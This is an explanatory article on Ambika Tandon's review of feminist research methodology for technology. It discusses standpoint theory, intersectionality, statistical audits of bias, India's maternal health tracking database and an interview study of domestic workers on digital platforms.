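# Ambika Tandon's feminist methodology for research on technology and AI

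## What the 2018 review says about knowledge and power

Feminist methodology is an approach to research in which researchers ask who produces knowledge, about whom and for whose benefit, and try to reduce the inequalities they find. It came out of the second wave of North American feminism and is now used in sociology, law, media studies and development work. *Feminist Methodology in Technology Research*, a literature review by the Indian researcher Ambika Tandon with contributions from Mukta Joshi, introduces the approach to people who study technology. The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian organisation that researches digital technology and policy, published it on 23 December 2018.

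Tandon was a Senior Policy Officer at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), where she worked on gender, privacy, the future of work and research methods, according to its profile *Ambika Tandon*. She has also worked with AWID, an international feminist organisation, and later became a PhD candidate in human geography at Cambridge, according to her biography in the *Author Archives* of CASTAC, which runs a blog on the anthropology of science and computing. Her doctoral research is on how women workers fare in India's platform economy (Data & Society, *Ambika Tandon*). In 2024, Data & Society, an American research institute, published a report on gig work that Tandon wrote with her former CIS colleague Aayush Rathi and others.

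She wrote the review because she thinks much technology and policy research never examines how it produces knowledge, and so never questions its own claim to neutrality. She adds that feminist approaches remain a minor strand in the study of technology. She offers no count of studies for either statement, so both are the impressions of someone who works in the field. The review has 28 pages and 161 notes. Its first half explains eight theoretical ideas, and its second half covers methods, from oral history to surveys. It touches on artificial intelligence only in a short passage on big data and one hypothetical study of automation.

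### From neutrality to standpoint

Tandon criticizes the "view from nowhere", the idea that a properly trained researcher can describe society from outside it. Tandon argues that research makes some people knowers and others the known. The people being studied lose authority over how their own lives are described, and what they know in unofficial forms stops counting as knowledge. The researchers do have a place in society, and it affects what they ask and what they accept as an answer. Tandon concludes in the abstract that the notion of objectivity "effaces power relations in the process of knowledge production".

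Black feminists and feminists from the global South applied the same argument to feminism itself, objecting that the second wave had treated the experiences of white, heterosexual women as those of all women. Researchers who worked amid political violence or without basic infrastructure added that standard methods assume conditions they did not have.

Standpoint theory goes further than saying that every researcher has a position. It claims that people on the receiving end of a power structure can know things about it that those in charge miss, so research should start from their experience. Tandon credits the philosopher Sandra Harding with pioneering this approach and cites Harding's *The Feminist Standpoint Theory Reader*. Tandon's example from technology is surveillance. Someone who studies it from the position of the people watched most closely, with attention to gender, can see how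 it pushes them towards "normal" behaviour. This effect is hard to notice from the position of the state or company doing the watching.

Tandon's account contains two closely related claims. The stronger is that marginalised people have knowledge of oppression that people at the centre *cannot* have. The weaker is that marginalised people's lives are the best place to begin an inquiry, which may then correct what they themselves believe. Tandon's wording often suggests the stronger claim, but she also writes that language and society shape all experience, which fits the weaker one better. Most of the objections below are much more serious for the stronger claim.

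The review's best explanation of why a worse position in society would give a better view of it comes from Nancy Hartsock's 1983 essay *The Feminist Standpoint*. Hartsock drew on historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society organises work shapes how its members think. For Marx, the wage looks like a fair exchange, but the employer keeps part of the value that workers create. Hartsock extended this analysis to the division of labour between men and women. People who do different work come to know different things, and the ruling group's view becomes accepted as the truth. The researcher's task is to uncover what that view hides. Tandon illustrates the idea with Sarah Roberts's research on workers in India, the Philippines and elsewhere in Asia who review disputed posts for platforms owned by companies in the global North. These workers suffer social and emotional harm that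 the platforms' users never see.

An advantage of Hartsock's version is that she explains how people gain the special knowledge, which is by doing the work. Her version also suggests a limit that Tandon does not spell out. A content moderator is well placed to know how moderation affects moderators, but not necessarily how the company sets its advertising prices.

Tandon then asks the same questions about research itself: who stands to gain or lose from a project, whose physical, mental and emotional labour goes into it, and whose money funds it. These questions lead her to advise researchers to rely less on proprietary software and support free and open-source tools.

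### Feminist empiricism and relativism

Feminist empiricists keep more of ordinary science. They hold that existing scientific methods can serve feminist ends once researchers remove bias and admit that their perspective is partial. Tandon takes the second condition from Donna Haraway's 1988 essay *The Science Question in Feminism and the Privilege of Partial Perspective*. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from somewhere in particular, and that researchers make it more objective by saying where. Most feminist work with statistics belongs to this school. Harding's complaint about it was that empiricists clean up the data and leave the researcher's own power unexamined. (The border between the schools is softer than Tandon's headings suggest. She uses the same Haraway essay elsewhere in the review to attack the all-seeing scientific observer.)

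Tandon wants to distinguish standpoint theory from relativism. In the review, relativism means treating the positions of researchers and of the people they study as equal. In her later work with Rathi, it means that there are many marginalised standpoints, each equally valid. The later sense is more useful for comparing methods.

In an invented example, an app sends cleaners to people's homes. Customers rate each visit out of five stars, and the app stops offering work to anyone whose average drops below 4.5. Is this fair to the cleaners?

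A feminist empiricist would start by comparing the ratings of cleaners who did similar jobs with similar punctuality, to check whether women or migrants still scored lower. She would also ask whether the ratings measure the quality of the cleaning or customers' prejudices, and report what the records leave out, such as caste.

A standpoint theorist would start with the cleaners, especially those the app has cut off. They might tell her that they do extra tasks unpaid because they fear a bad rating. She would not learn this from the ratings, since such a visit ends with five stars. She would then use their accounts to examine the 4.5 rule and who benefits from it.

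A relativist would collect accounts from several groups of cleaners and give each the same standing, even when they disagree. Suppose a woman with years on the app likes the ratings because they protect her from a supervisor's favouritism, while a newcomer says they force her to work unpaid. The relativist would report both accounts. The empiricist would look for data on how common each experience is. The standpoint theorist would ask what arrangement of power would produce both, and would be willing to say that one account reveals more of that arrangement than the other.

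### The researcher's position, and what research is for

Positionality is a researcher's social position (class, caste, gender, language, employer) and its effect on what they can learn. Reflexivity is the practice of examining that position, and one's choices, throughout a study and reporting their effects. Tandon presents both as ways of putting researchers under the same scrutiny as the people they study, but reports that several feminists doubt whether they achieve this. She also notes that feminist researchers try to dismantle hierarchies of knowledge while holding a privileged place in one.

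Intersectionality complicates every position described so far. It is the idea that gender, caste, class and other divisions combine to produce experiences that none of them explains alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in her 1989 article *Demarginalising the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She argued that an analysis of race alone or of gender alone leaves out what happens to Black women. Similarly, if a study reports one result for "women" and another for "migrants", both results may be false for migrant women.

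Tandon also reports the scholar Jennifer Nash's doubts about intersectionality. Nash argues that researchers who study "Black women" instead of "women" may still treat the smaller group as uniform. She also finds it unclear whether intersectionality is a theory of everyone's identity, including privileged people's, or only of marginalized people's. According to Tandon, Crenshaw judged categories such as "women" pragmatically, by who uses them and for what purpose.

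Tandon moves last from understanding to action, reasoning that if no research is neutral, feminists should choose their political goals openly and design studies to serve them. Action researchers do this by intervening directly in a situation, supplying activists with evidence, or documenting their struggles. Their work often overlaps with participatory research, in which the people studied help set the questions, collect the data or use the results. Extractive research, by contrast, takes information from a community and returns nothing to it. Years later, Tandon and her co-authors on the CASTAC blog were still asking how they could be "less extractive" towards the workers they wrote about.

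This step in the argument is weaker than the earlier ones. Even if neutrality is impossible, researchers still have to decide which goals a study should serve and what to do when their findings embarrass the movement they support. Tandon says that a political purpose lets researchers examine their own objectives critically, but she doesn't explain how to do so.

### Objections to standpoint theory

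Tandon attributes to the philosopher Linda Alcoff both the objection that oral testimony is anecdotal and the opposite worry that sociologists who search many testimonies for patterns lose what is unique in each. In the article Tandon cites, *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Alcoff mainly asks whether academics, whose posts authorise them to theorise about other people's needs and goals, have any legitimate authority to do so, especially when those people are less privileged.

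Tandon doesn't directly answer the point about anecdotes in the review, but her pages on critical realism provide the basis for an answer. Critical realists distinguish what people experience from the events that occur, whether or not anyone experiences them, and from the mechanisms that cause those events. In the cleaning example, one woman's story of losing work is an experience, all the cut-offs are events, and the 4.5 rule is a mechanism. A researcher can find the rule through a single story, but she needs the empiricist's data to learn how many people it has hurt.

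Lorraine Code, another philosopher, worries that researchers who treat testimony uncritically may appropriate the perspective of the people they interview. They also give academics a reason to keep dismissing unconventional methods if they use them less rigorously than conventional ones. The proposed solution is to apply the same rigour to both. Tandon notes in her discussion of digital storytelling that people tell their lives from partial memories and arrange them so that they seem to lead somewhere. This scrutiny seems right, but a researcher who decides which parts of a testimony to believe takes back some of the authority that standpoint theorists wanted to give the speaker. Some feminists reduce this problem by asking the women they study to help interpret the accounts.

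In Tandon's summary, Chandra Talpade Mohanty objects that feminists in the global North write about "Third World women" as one uniformly oppressed group, whatever their class, caste, religion or sexuality. In *Under Western Eyes* (1984), Mohanty denies that there is any "universal patriarchal framework" for such scholarship to resist, and insists that analysts place their work within a particular global balance of power. Tandon sees the same fault in standpoint theorists who romanticise "the oppressed". She recommends studying the structures and processes that produced people's experience alongside the experience itself, and remembering that marginalised groups are not all equally silenced. Standpoint theorists who accept both Mohanty's argument and this recommendation have to say exactly whose standpoint they mean, and in relation to which power.

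Finally, Tandon cites the Indian sociologist Sharmila Rege for the criticism that standpoint theory puts the burden on marginalised people to speak about their own experience, in universities and in politics. She writes that critics who say this prefer "positionality", a term she uses here for more than a researcher's social position. It includes the view that anyone may speak on behalf of the marginalised if they acknowledge their own place in the hierarchy, because no place in it gives exclusive access to the truth, an idea she takes from the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett.

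### Rege's argument for a Dalit feminist standpoint

The citation is misleading, because Rege was defending standpoint theory. The full title of her paper *Dalit Women Talk Differently* (1998) ends with "Towards a Dalit Feminist Standpoint Position". Her parallel essay, *A dalit feminist standpoint*, published in November 1998, sets out the case for that position. Dalit and Bahujan people are disadvantaged by caste, Adivasi people are indigenous, and Savarna people benefit from caste privilege.

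Rege argues that Indian feminists of the 1970s and 1980s built their politics on "women's experience" but meant the experience of middle-class, upper-caste women, while Dalit activists wrote as if all Dalits were men. Women's organisations in the left-wing parties treated caste as a part of class, and independent women's groups overlooked it by treating all women as sisters. Rege shows that among the dominant upper castes, violence against women often takes the form of dowry deaths and control by the family. Dalit women are more likely to face rape and assault in public and at work, as a collective threat. Campaigns against dowry and rape that ignored caste were therefore based on a mistaken picture of violence against women. This is a good example of the modest claim, since starting from Dalit women's lives reveals a pattern that other people can then check.

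Rege was answering the scholar Gopal Guru, who had argued in 1995 that social location determines how people see reality, so that non-Dalit women represent Dalit women's issues less validly and less authentically. Rege agreed that Dalit women must name their difference, but she feared that treating direct experience as the test of authentic knowledge would lead to a narrow identity politics. In her account, "Dalit woman" is itself a mixed and even contradictory category, and the Dalit feminist standpoint must stay open to revision. She rejected relativism just as firmly, and claimed that this standpoint has a higher emancipatory status than other positions.

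Maunder (2023), in *Reading Dalit Feminist Praxis as Strategic Essentialism*, quotes the conclusion of the Rege paper that Tandon cites. Rege writes there that non-Dalit feminists cannot "speak as" or "for the" Dalit women, though they can "reinvent themselves as dalit feminists". The review's "positionality" lets anyone speak on behalf of the marginalised after a suitable acknowledgement, which is close to what Rege rules out. Rege also writes that other groups "must educate themselves" about the histories and struggles of the marginalised. This is close to the burden objection and may be what Tandon had in mind, but Rege treats it as a duty that comes with the standpoint, not a reason to give the standpoint up. It also answers the burden objection better than the review does, because it shifts work to privileged people without giving them the right to speak.

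Chhaya Datar replied to Rege in 1999, as Maunder recounts, that the interests of women in the lowest castes often conflict with those of higher-caste women, so presenting Dalit women's vision as the most liberating for all women obscures the reality of caste. S. Anand points out in *On claiming dalit subjectivity* (Seminar, 2006) that Rege was herself a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste group, and questions the habit of treating "Dalit" as a perspective that others can adopt. Rege also gives no way to distinguish a feminist who has reinvented herself from one who has only changed her vocabulary.

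The debate also had limited practical effect. It exposed both the Savarna character of independent Indian feminism and male dominance in Dalit politics, but Desai finds in *Dalit and autonomous feminisms in India* (2021) that men still dominate Dalit politics decades later.

The misreading matters more than most footnote errors because Rege's paper is the only work on Dalit feminism that Tandon cites. Elsewhere in the review, caste appears only in lists of social divisions. Dalit feminists give it a much larger role. For instance, Geetha argues in *Rethinking Knowledge, Unthinking the Brahminical* (2025) that any theory of gender in South Asia has to treat caste as part of what makes gender what it is.

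### How far to rely on the review

Tandon names no databases, search terms or dates, and gives no criteria for including a work, so a reader can't tell whether she rejected an author or never came across them. This weakness is tolerable in an introduction to a large field, but it is more serious when she writes about what feminists in general hold, or when she presents a school and its critics in a couple of sentences each.

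Her method is also in some tension with her recommendations. She criticises hierarchies that decide whose knowledge counts, and she admires historians who work from gossip, anecdotes and fan fiction. Yet her own history of feminist methodology rests on what she calls "authoritative sources of knowledge such as published papers and books", with a few activist websites and online articles used mostly as examples. She is open about this and says that the review "actively constructs" a history, implicitly conceding that someone else could construct another. But she says nothing about her own class, caste or language, or about how working for a policy organisation affected her choices, although she asks other researchers for that kind of account.

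Several cross-references in the review's notes also point to the wrong entry. Three cite note 4 for the African feminist Amina Mama, whose work is in note 5. Given the problems with how the review treats Rege and, to a lesser degree, Alcoff, anyone who wants to build on a particular claim in it should read the original work first.

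## Studying data systems and AI with feminist methods

Feminist researchers have often preferred interviews and life histories to statistics, because interviews and life histories let people describe their lives in their own words. In the second half of her review, Tandon argues for using both. Statistics can show how large an inequality is and whether it is growing. Campaigners for equality at work, for instance, have used figures on unequal pay and the care women provide at home. She adds that statistics are more useful for lobbying governments, while methods that explore people's identities and relationships are more useful for change within a community.

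Statistics can also mislead through the choice of what to count. Researchers studying migration in the global North found that the figures on women mostly covered trafficking, while the figures on migrant labour mostly covered men. A government relying on these figures would see female migrants as victims or dependants and overlook those who had come to work.

### Survey questions and scales

The wording of a question matters too. Tandon cites a study in which asking respondents whether anyone had forced them into sexual activity got a greater response than asking whether anyone had raped them. She gives no figures, and doesn't say whether "greater response" means more answers or more people answering yes. The difference probably arises because a woman asked about rape has to classify what happened to her rather than just report it, and she may think the word doesn't apply to, say, a husband.

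The researcher then has to decide which of the described events count as rape, so she takes over some of the respondent's authority. Tandon also reports a theory that descriptive questions work a little like consciousness raising, the feminist practice of sharing personal experiences in a group to find their political causes. If so, answering the survey may change how respondents think, and researchers who survey the same women again may not be able to compare the two sets of answers directly.

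Scales that measure a single form of oppression have a different weakness. Such a scale might add up a woman's answers about how often she has experienced various kinds of sexist treatment. Suppose a manager insults a Dalit woman. She may not be able to separate gender from caste in the insult, and if she attributes it to caste, she won't report it as sexism. A Savarna woman with the same manager has fewer possible explanations for an insult. The Dalit woman can therefore get a lower score for sexism even if the manager treats her worse.

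In her work on sexual harassment and gender discrimination, the sociologist Catherine Harnois built three regression models to avoid analysing gender alone. Such models estimate how an outcome varies with each of several factors while the others stay fixed. Tandon says only that the models cover the two problems "together and separately". Harnois presumably separated them because race or class may matter more for one than for the other, and a combined measure of sexism would obscure the difference.

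### What an average can hide

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses software to shortlist job applicants, and an auditor has the results for 2,000 people.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savarna men | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Dalit men | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Savarna women | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Dalit women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The rate for all women is 47%, against 49.5% for all men, and an auditor might dismiss a gap of 2.5 points. The average for women looks acceptable because nine in ten of them are Savarna. Sorting by caste alone gives 32.5% for Dalit applicants, which reveals a problem but understates it for the women and overstates it for the men. Regression fixes this only if the model includes a term for the combination of gender and caste, which is the statistical version of intersectionality. A simple linear model with only one term for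 each would wrongly estimate about 31% for Dalit women and 34% for Dalit men.

Tandon doesn't mention that splitting the data leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the estimates less certain. If only ten Dalit women had applied and the software had shortlisted two, the rate would still be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%. The auditor could not rule out that the software treats them like everyone else. Researchers who want to compare small groups usually have to recruit more people from them than a random sample would include.

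Tandon also describes an opposite proposal from the legal scholar Jerry Kang, which is to remove categories such as gender and class from a dataset when the researchers' own biases might do harm. An analyst who can't see that an applicant is a Dalit woman can't judge her more harshly for it, but also can't discover the 20%. Tandon would therefore use this method only where nothing else controls the bias, and she warns that it may hinder later research on trends. Researchers could lose less information by hiding the categories only while they grade individual cases and restoring them for the analysis.

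### Big data and algorithms

For big data, Tandon relies mostly on a 2018 article by the media scholars Mary Elizabeth Luka and Mélanie Millette. They propose beginning with how people made the dataset, and they reject both the enthusiasm for big data as a cheap way to study whole populations and the view that feminists should abandon it for small, detailed studies. People decide which events a dataset records and which categories it uses, and they clean the results. One of Tandon's examples is airport body scanners that classify passengers by sex, where a transgender passenger can set off an alarm because the designers did not plan for their body.

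She applies similar care to consent. People who post in public may not have meant their posts to be used in research, so she favours asking them over assuming they agree. It's hard to see how researchers could do this for millions of posts, and the review doesn't reconcile this advice with its openness to big data.

Luka and Millette also propose "speculation" as a research method. Researchers imagine alternative futures, ideally together with participants, and then try to bring about particular ones. Tandon's example is Coding Rights, a Brazilian organisation that imagined a transfeminist future in which algorithms are no longer part of a system of domination. She gives it one sentence and doesn't say what the participants did or produced. Speculation can remind designers that they could have built a system differently. However, it isn't clear what would count as a failed speculation, whereas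 a survey can turn out to be wrong. The method seems better suited to setting aims for a new system than to finding out what an existing one does.

Apart from Coding Rights, the review's main suggestion relevant to AI is that a study of automation's effects on women could ask participants what they understand by "feminization" at work, instead of treating women as a biological category with uniform experiences. The word usually refers to a job coming to be seen as women's work, often with a loss of pay or status. The question could be useful because workers may disagree. One might say her job is feminized because managers prefer to hire women for it, and another because wages fell after women arrived.

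### Automation and women's jobs in India

Two months after the review, Tandon and Rathi (2019), in *A Gendered ‘Future of Work’?*, examined how automation might affect women workers in India. The paper follows the advice to split the category "women", but not the suggestion to ask workers about feminization, because its analysis of skills and automation draws on published research and official statistics. Women from oppressed castes and Adivasi communities are more likely to be in the labour force than upper-caste Hindu women, who hold a larger share of regular salaried jobs. Tandon and Rathi attribute the higher participation of lower-caste women to distress more than choice, so treating participation as a sign of equality would wrongly suggest that these women are better off than upper-caste women.

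They also argue that "skill" is partly a social judgement. Midwifery takes great skill but ranks low in India because "lower" castes traditionally practised it. A forecast that sorts jobs by skill builds in this judgement, although Tandon and Rathi still use such forecasts. According to one theory they discuss, computers mainly replace routine mental work. Women in outsourced office services would then be at high risk, while the many women in informal manual jobs would at first be safer than men. Women would lose out later, as growth moved to highly skilled digital jobs in which few of them work. This forecast assumed that complex mental work would remain safe from machines, which was more reasonable in 2019 than it is now.

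According to a later report on Indian construction, covered by Counterview (2025), builders increasingly prefer male migrants from northern and eastern states, which pushes out Bhil Adivasi women from Gujarat, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh. A figure for all women would understate this loss of work. Employers also recruit couples together, which undermines the woman's status as a worker in her own right.

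### The Mother and Child Tracking System

India's health ministry trialled the Mother and Child Tracking System in 2009 and extended it nationwide in 2011, so that health workers could follow each pregnant woman and young child by name. By 2018 the database covered 120 million pregnant women and 110 million children, according to Privacy International's *India’s Mother and Child Tracking System*. Tandon, in *Big Data and Reproductive Health in India* (2019), evaluated it as a data-driven health programme and asked what it could contribute to big data on reproductive health. She did desk research, using government reports, policy documents, journal articles and press coverage.

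According to Privacy International's summary of CIS's findings, staff collect more than the ministry's announcement listed, including women's need for sterilisation counselling and which welfare schemes they use. They write the data on paper, and operators later type it into the system, which generates work plans for health workers. In some districts the average delay was 72 days, about a quarter of a pregnancy, so a plan could easily come too late for the check-up it was meant to prompt.

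In *Why Does Reproductive Health Surveillance in India Need Our Urgent Attention?*, an essay from February 2019, Rathi and Tandon argue that health monitoring is a form of surveillance and that better data would not remove the danger. Privacy International recommends faster data entry, and in some areas health workers using the newer Reproductive and Child Health portal enter data on tablets in real time. This shortens the delay but, without adequate safeguards, makes it easier for information about women's reproductive choices to leak. In 2016 a minister proposed linking records of pregnancies and abortions to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, to deter sex-selective abortion. Rathi and Tandon expect unmarried and disabled women to suffer most from such visibility, because they already face the most stigma.

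Rathi and Tandon also object to what the system leaves out. Indian family planning has a history of sterilisation targets, and the new databases still treat reproductive health as a medical matter that depends on individual behaviour. They cite a Guttmacher Institute finding that 60% of women in India report having no control over decisions about their healthcare. If a woman misses a check-up, the record may make it look like her failure even if her husband made the decision.

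This account of the risks is persuasive, but it rests on documents and earlier research and doesn't establish how often the harms occur. On the other hand, Privacy International reports evidence that combining the system with a cash benefit significantly increased births in health facilities, though many women had trouble getting the money. King's College London's *Digital health data and gendered disembodiment in India* explains that under the newer portal, neither the mother nor the frontline health worker can receive the payment until the worker uploads the data.

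The case study and the essay apply several of the review's ideas by examining how officials construct the data, whose interests it serves, and which women are most exposed. Standpoint theory would also require them to start from the accounts of women in the database, but they don't. A team including Kerry Scott showed that such a study was feasible. In Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, the team held 59 interviews with health workers, data entry operators and officials, and 12 focus groups in which pregnant women discussed sharing their data.

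The database also records caste, which complicates the review's statistical advice. Researchers need caste data to find a pattern like the one in the table above, but the ministry links it to each woman's name, address and pregnancy. In the Centre for Internet and Society's *To be Counted When They Count You*, Noopur Raval warns about the possible harms of breaking data down by gender and about collecting data on women without their participation. An anonymous sample survey would provide much of the statistical benefit without a named record for every woman.

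### Research led by workers and community groups

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) moved closer to participatory research in a 2019–20 project on health data that Tandon co-led, described in its *Reclaiming the right to privacy*. Grassroots partners, including a domestic workers' union and groups working with trans people, led some of the research. Many respondents were eligible for welfare schemes they had never heard of. Others could not get benefits because they lacked an Aadhaar card or their documents contained errors. People who face stigma, such as trans people, people living with HIV and single women seeking abortions, were the most likely to lose access. This supports the prediction from desk research about unmarried women, though CIS's summary gives no numbers and covers welfare systems in general.

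Partners can have much smaller roles than this. When the research institute ISST studied digitalisation among India's community health workers, the workers' collectives gave researchers valuable help with reaching participants and organising fieldwork and workshops, but that is a different role from choosing the research questions.

*Women's Labour Rights in an Era of Digitalisation* (2025), by the network of women's rights organisations APWLD, is based on feminist participatory action research with women workers across Asia. It reports digital surveillance and algorithmic control in ordinary workplaces as well as on platforms. Nurses in the Philippines connect understaffing and guaranteed rest time with patient safety, and their experience shows that tools meant for efficiency can add to workloads while care remains overstretched. Factory workers in Indonesia used the research to reconnect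 with an independent union after company-backed unions had signed agreements without their consent. The experiences of participants who already belong to organised groups, as the Indonesian workers did, may not be typical.

Data workers, who label the text, images and video that developers use to train AI models, are harder to involve. According to Just Tech's *AI Labor in Asia*, companies make them sign nondisclosure agreements, monitor them with algorithms and blacklist those who dissent, so a worker who becomes a co-researcher may risk her job. Companies also disguise the work with titles such as "process executive". A survey would probably miss many data workers if it asked whether they worked in AI, and would find more if it asked what they did on their last shift.

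## The interview study of domestic workers on digital platforms

Rathi and Tandon used feminist methods most fully in a study of platformisation, the entry of digital intermediaries into a line of work. They studied domestic work, which in India is done mostly by Dalit, Bahujan and Adivasi women and has been largely excluded from labour law. Supporters of the new platforms said they would formalise the sector, while critics expected them to reproduce the old exploitation and make it harder to tell who the employer was. *Platforms, Power, & Politics* (2021) examines both views. The Feminist Internet Research Network (FIRN), run by the Association for Progressive Communications, supported the project.

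### Whom the team interviewed, and whom they believed

Between June and November 2019 the team held 65 semi-structured interviews, 32 in Delhi and 33 in Bengaluru. They interviewed 41 workers, 17 companies, four unions and three government bodies, and also ran two focus groups with workers in Delhi. Of the 41 workers, 29 had registered with a platform at some point, though some had never found work through one. The other 12 had never registered, which gave the team a comparison. Rathi and Tandon conducted interviews in Delhi, and organisers from the Domestic Workers Rights Union (DWRU) interviewed workers in Bengaluru.

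The team started from standpoint theory, but they also wanted to know how companies and officials described the sector. Tandon and Rathi (2019) explain their approach in *Doing Standpoint Theory*, an essay they published during the fieldwork. They took from relativism the practice of collecting several standpoints, which also kept them from assuming that all domestic workers share one standpoint. But they rejected the relativist idea that each standpoint is an "equally valid truth". Where accounts conflicted, they used the workers' accounts to challenge those of companies and governments.

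This hybrid framework could easily become circular, because researchers who always side with workers will always find that workers are right. The report mostly avoids this by including findings that are favourable to some companies and a few that are unflattering to workers. In its most informative passages, the workers' and companies' accounts fit together.

### Three types of platform

When the Centre for Internet and Society announced the project, it expected two types of platform: marketplaces, where workers post profiles, and on-demand services, where an algorithm matches workers with customers. During the research, the team identified a third type, the digital placement agency, which uses a database to do the work of a traditional recruitment agency.

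| | Marketplace | On-demand | Digital placement agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work offered | Short jobs or regular posts | Short cleaning jobs | Regular part-time or full-time posts |
| Who sets the pay | Worker and employer | Company | Company, near the going rate |
| How the company earns money | Employer pays about ₹100–500 once | Company takes a commission on each job | Employer pays ₹5,000–10,000, once or monthly |
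| Role after hiring | Usually none | Controls tasks, timing and conduct | Handles complaints and finds replacements |
| Example | Helper4u | Urban Company | Homedruid |

The typology is probably the study's most useful contribution, because people usually associate "platform work" with Uber's on-demand model, and most of the companies' effects on workers depended on the type of company. On-demand companies could still choose whether to employ their workers. Most treated cleaners as independent contractors, but Broomberg and CleanPro employed theirs, with a starting salary of ₹12,000–14,000 a month and contributions to social security.

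### How on-demand companies managed cleaners

On-demand companies set the price, tasks and time allowed for each job. They kept between 20% and 70% of what the customer paid. On a ₹1,000 booking, a cleaner would therefore receive ₹300 to ₹800, before paying for travel and supplies. The report's comparison of the three types gives the typical commission as "20-30% or more", which suggests that 70% was an extreme.

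Some companies also took a deposit of up to ₹5,000 when a cleaner joined, at least a third of a month's wages for most workers. Some cleaners stayed because they could get it back only if they left on the company's terms. Rathi and Tandon call this a new form of bonded labour. The phrase seems too strong, since workers could still quit if they gave up the deposit.

Customers rated workers, but workers could not rate customers, although Quikr let them phone in complaints. A cleaner in a Delhi focus group said the company would deactivate anyone whose rating fell below four stars, and that customers used this threat to get extra work done. No worker in the sample knew how the platforms calculated ratings.

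Rathi and Tandon distinguish four forms of surveillance:

- **Algorithmic:** Urban Company and Housejoy tracked cleaners by GPS, required photographs before and after each job, and recorded when it began and ended.
- **Managerial:** staff phoned workers whose accounts had gone quiet or who, according to the company's predictions, needed to buy more cleaning products.
- **Customer:** some apps showed customers where the worker was, and companies sold police and background checks.
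- **Domestic:** men in the family often controlled the phone a woman used. One company, Taskbob, texted a woman's husband each time she received a job posting.

The evidence for these practices varies. Workers described feeling dehumanised by the monitoring, and several suspected that the calls about cleaning products were a way to sell them overpriced stock, which the report presents as their hypothesis. Urban Company itself announced that it had introduced facial recognition to check workers' identities, and the Taskbob example comes from a 2016 newspaper article.

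### What "partner" and "efficiency" meant to workers

Companies called their contractors "partners". Lawyers and scholars argue over whether such workers are really employees, but the cleaners in one Delhi focus group objected more simply that a partner has bargaining power and they had none. One of them, Aditya, said that the company did what it wanted and the workers had to obey.

The same group said they weren't demanding employment benefits while they were still struggling with high commissions, falling pay and growing workloads. In its summary of the project, the Centre for Internet and Society nevertheless recommends that the law treat on-demand companies as employers. The recommendation is reasonable because employment status could give workers a way to contest pay and workload. But it came from the researchers, and the report is more convincing because it records that the workers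 had other priorities.

Workers also understood "efficiency" differently. Platforms promise to match supply with demand quickly, but a worker would call a platform efficient if it soon found her a suitable job, which many marketplaces failed to do. Jyoti, in Delhi, said that of 200 people who registered in her area, one woman got a call. Savitri, in Bengaluru, had children to look after, and her only offer in six months was for a job in Mumbai.

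The interviews with managers were useful here, because managers at every company said they had more workers than they needed. Customers could find someone quickly because so many workers were waiting. Rathi and Tandon argue that companies create this surplus to satisfy customers while keeping commissions high and wages low. The claim about customers is well supported, but the claim about commissions can apply only to on-demand companies, since marketplaces charge workers nothing.

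### What the apps and managers revealed

The researchers also looked at platforms from the customer's side. Most marketplaces and placement agencies let customers filter workers by characteristics such as gender, age, language, religion and home region, and one, Bookmyhousemaids, included caste. Tandon later wrote on an LSE blog that all of the more than 20 companies they reviewed had demographic filters. "Most" is safer, because the report says that one agency, Domestic For You, refused to let customers choose workers this way.

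Workers could hardly have revealed the filters in interviews, because a Muslim woman whom customers screen out isn't told so and may conclude that the platform has no work. Inspecting an app doesn't show how many customers use a filter, but managers gave some indication of how common such preferences were. Housmaid said that customers' demands about gender, region, religion and caste made workers hard to place.

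Managers also helped to explain why men did almost all the on-demand cleaning, although women do most cleaning in traditional domestic work. Companies said that few women applied. Rathi and Tandon attribute this to women's limited access to smartphones and the difficulty of travelling across a city, and add that machines and chemicals made "deep cleaning" look like men's work. But a manager in Delhi said his company didn't hire women as cleaners at all, because he couldn't guarantee their safety in so many homes. When a company doesn't hire women, we can learn little from the number who apply about whether they want the job.

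Some of the men also looked down on domestic work. When one company added bathrooms to its deep-cleaning service, some cleaners objected that this was work for lower castes. Rahul, in Delhi, said that he and his colleagues were "not domestic workers".

### What workers gained

Several findings complicate the critique. Some workers wanted an intermediary, because a company could take their side against an employer. Annapurnamma, who found work through a placement agency in Bengaluru, said that employers didn't listen to workers who came on their own. Prabhu, also in Bengaluru, could phone his company when a customer asked for unpaid extra work. Workers could get this help only where managers were easy to reach, mostly at smaller firms.

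Platforms also helped women who had no contacts in the trade. Reema had separated from her husband, and her daughter needed surgery. After months of asking friends for work, she searched Google and registered on a marketplace. Experienced workers mostly relied on word of mouth and treated platforms as a fallback. Unlike many offline agencies, digital placement agencies usually charged workers no registration fee. The researchers found no evidence that digital platforms took part in trafficking.

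Across the three types, wages matched or slightly exceeded those elsewhere. On-demand cleaners earned the most per hour, though the hourly figure left out unpaid travel, waiting and training. The report doesn't publish the wages workers reported, so readers can't check how large the difference is or how much of it remains after counting the unpaid time.

### Limits of the sample

The team worked in two large cities before the pandemic. They expected similar results in other major cities but more variation in smaller ones. They could not have drawn a representative sample, because nobody knows how many domestic workers India has. *Precarity Amplified*, a journal article on technology and gender in the sector, cites an official count of 4.75 million and an International Labour Organization estimate of 20 to 80 million.

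An appendix gives the background of only 32 of the 41 workers. The other nine are all from Bengaluru, where the union organisers did the interviews. The appendix records 11 workers as Dalit-Bahujan and 9 as Savarna, while 12 did not disclose their caste. It has no separate category for Adivasi workers. These numbers are too small to compare castes, yet the report states that men and women of all castes are equally distributed in cooking. Only three of the 32 worked solely as cooks. The claim also fits poorly with the report's own discussion of Savarna households that refuse food cooked by oppressed-caste workers.

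The favourable account of placement agencies is also thinly supported, as only three profiled workers used one. Gender and platform type overlap, since the on-demand cleaners were nearly all men, while the marketplace workers whom the report quotes were mostly women. Much of the testimony about ratings and the word "partner" therefore comes from men, some of whom did not consider themselves domestic workers. This testimony is good evidence about on-demand work, but the study can't show whether women would have experienced it the same way.

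### Surveillance at the gate

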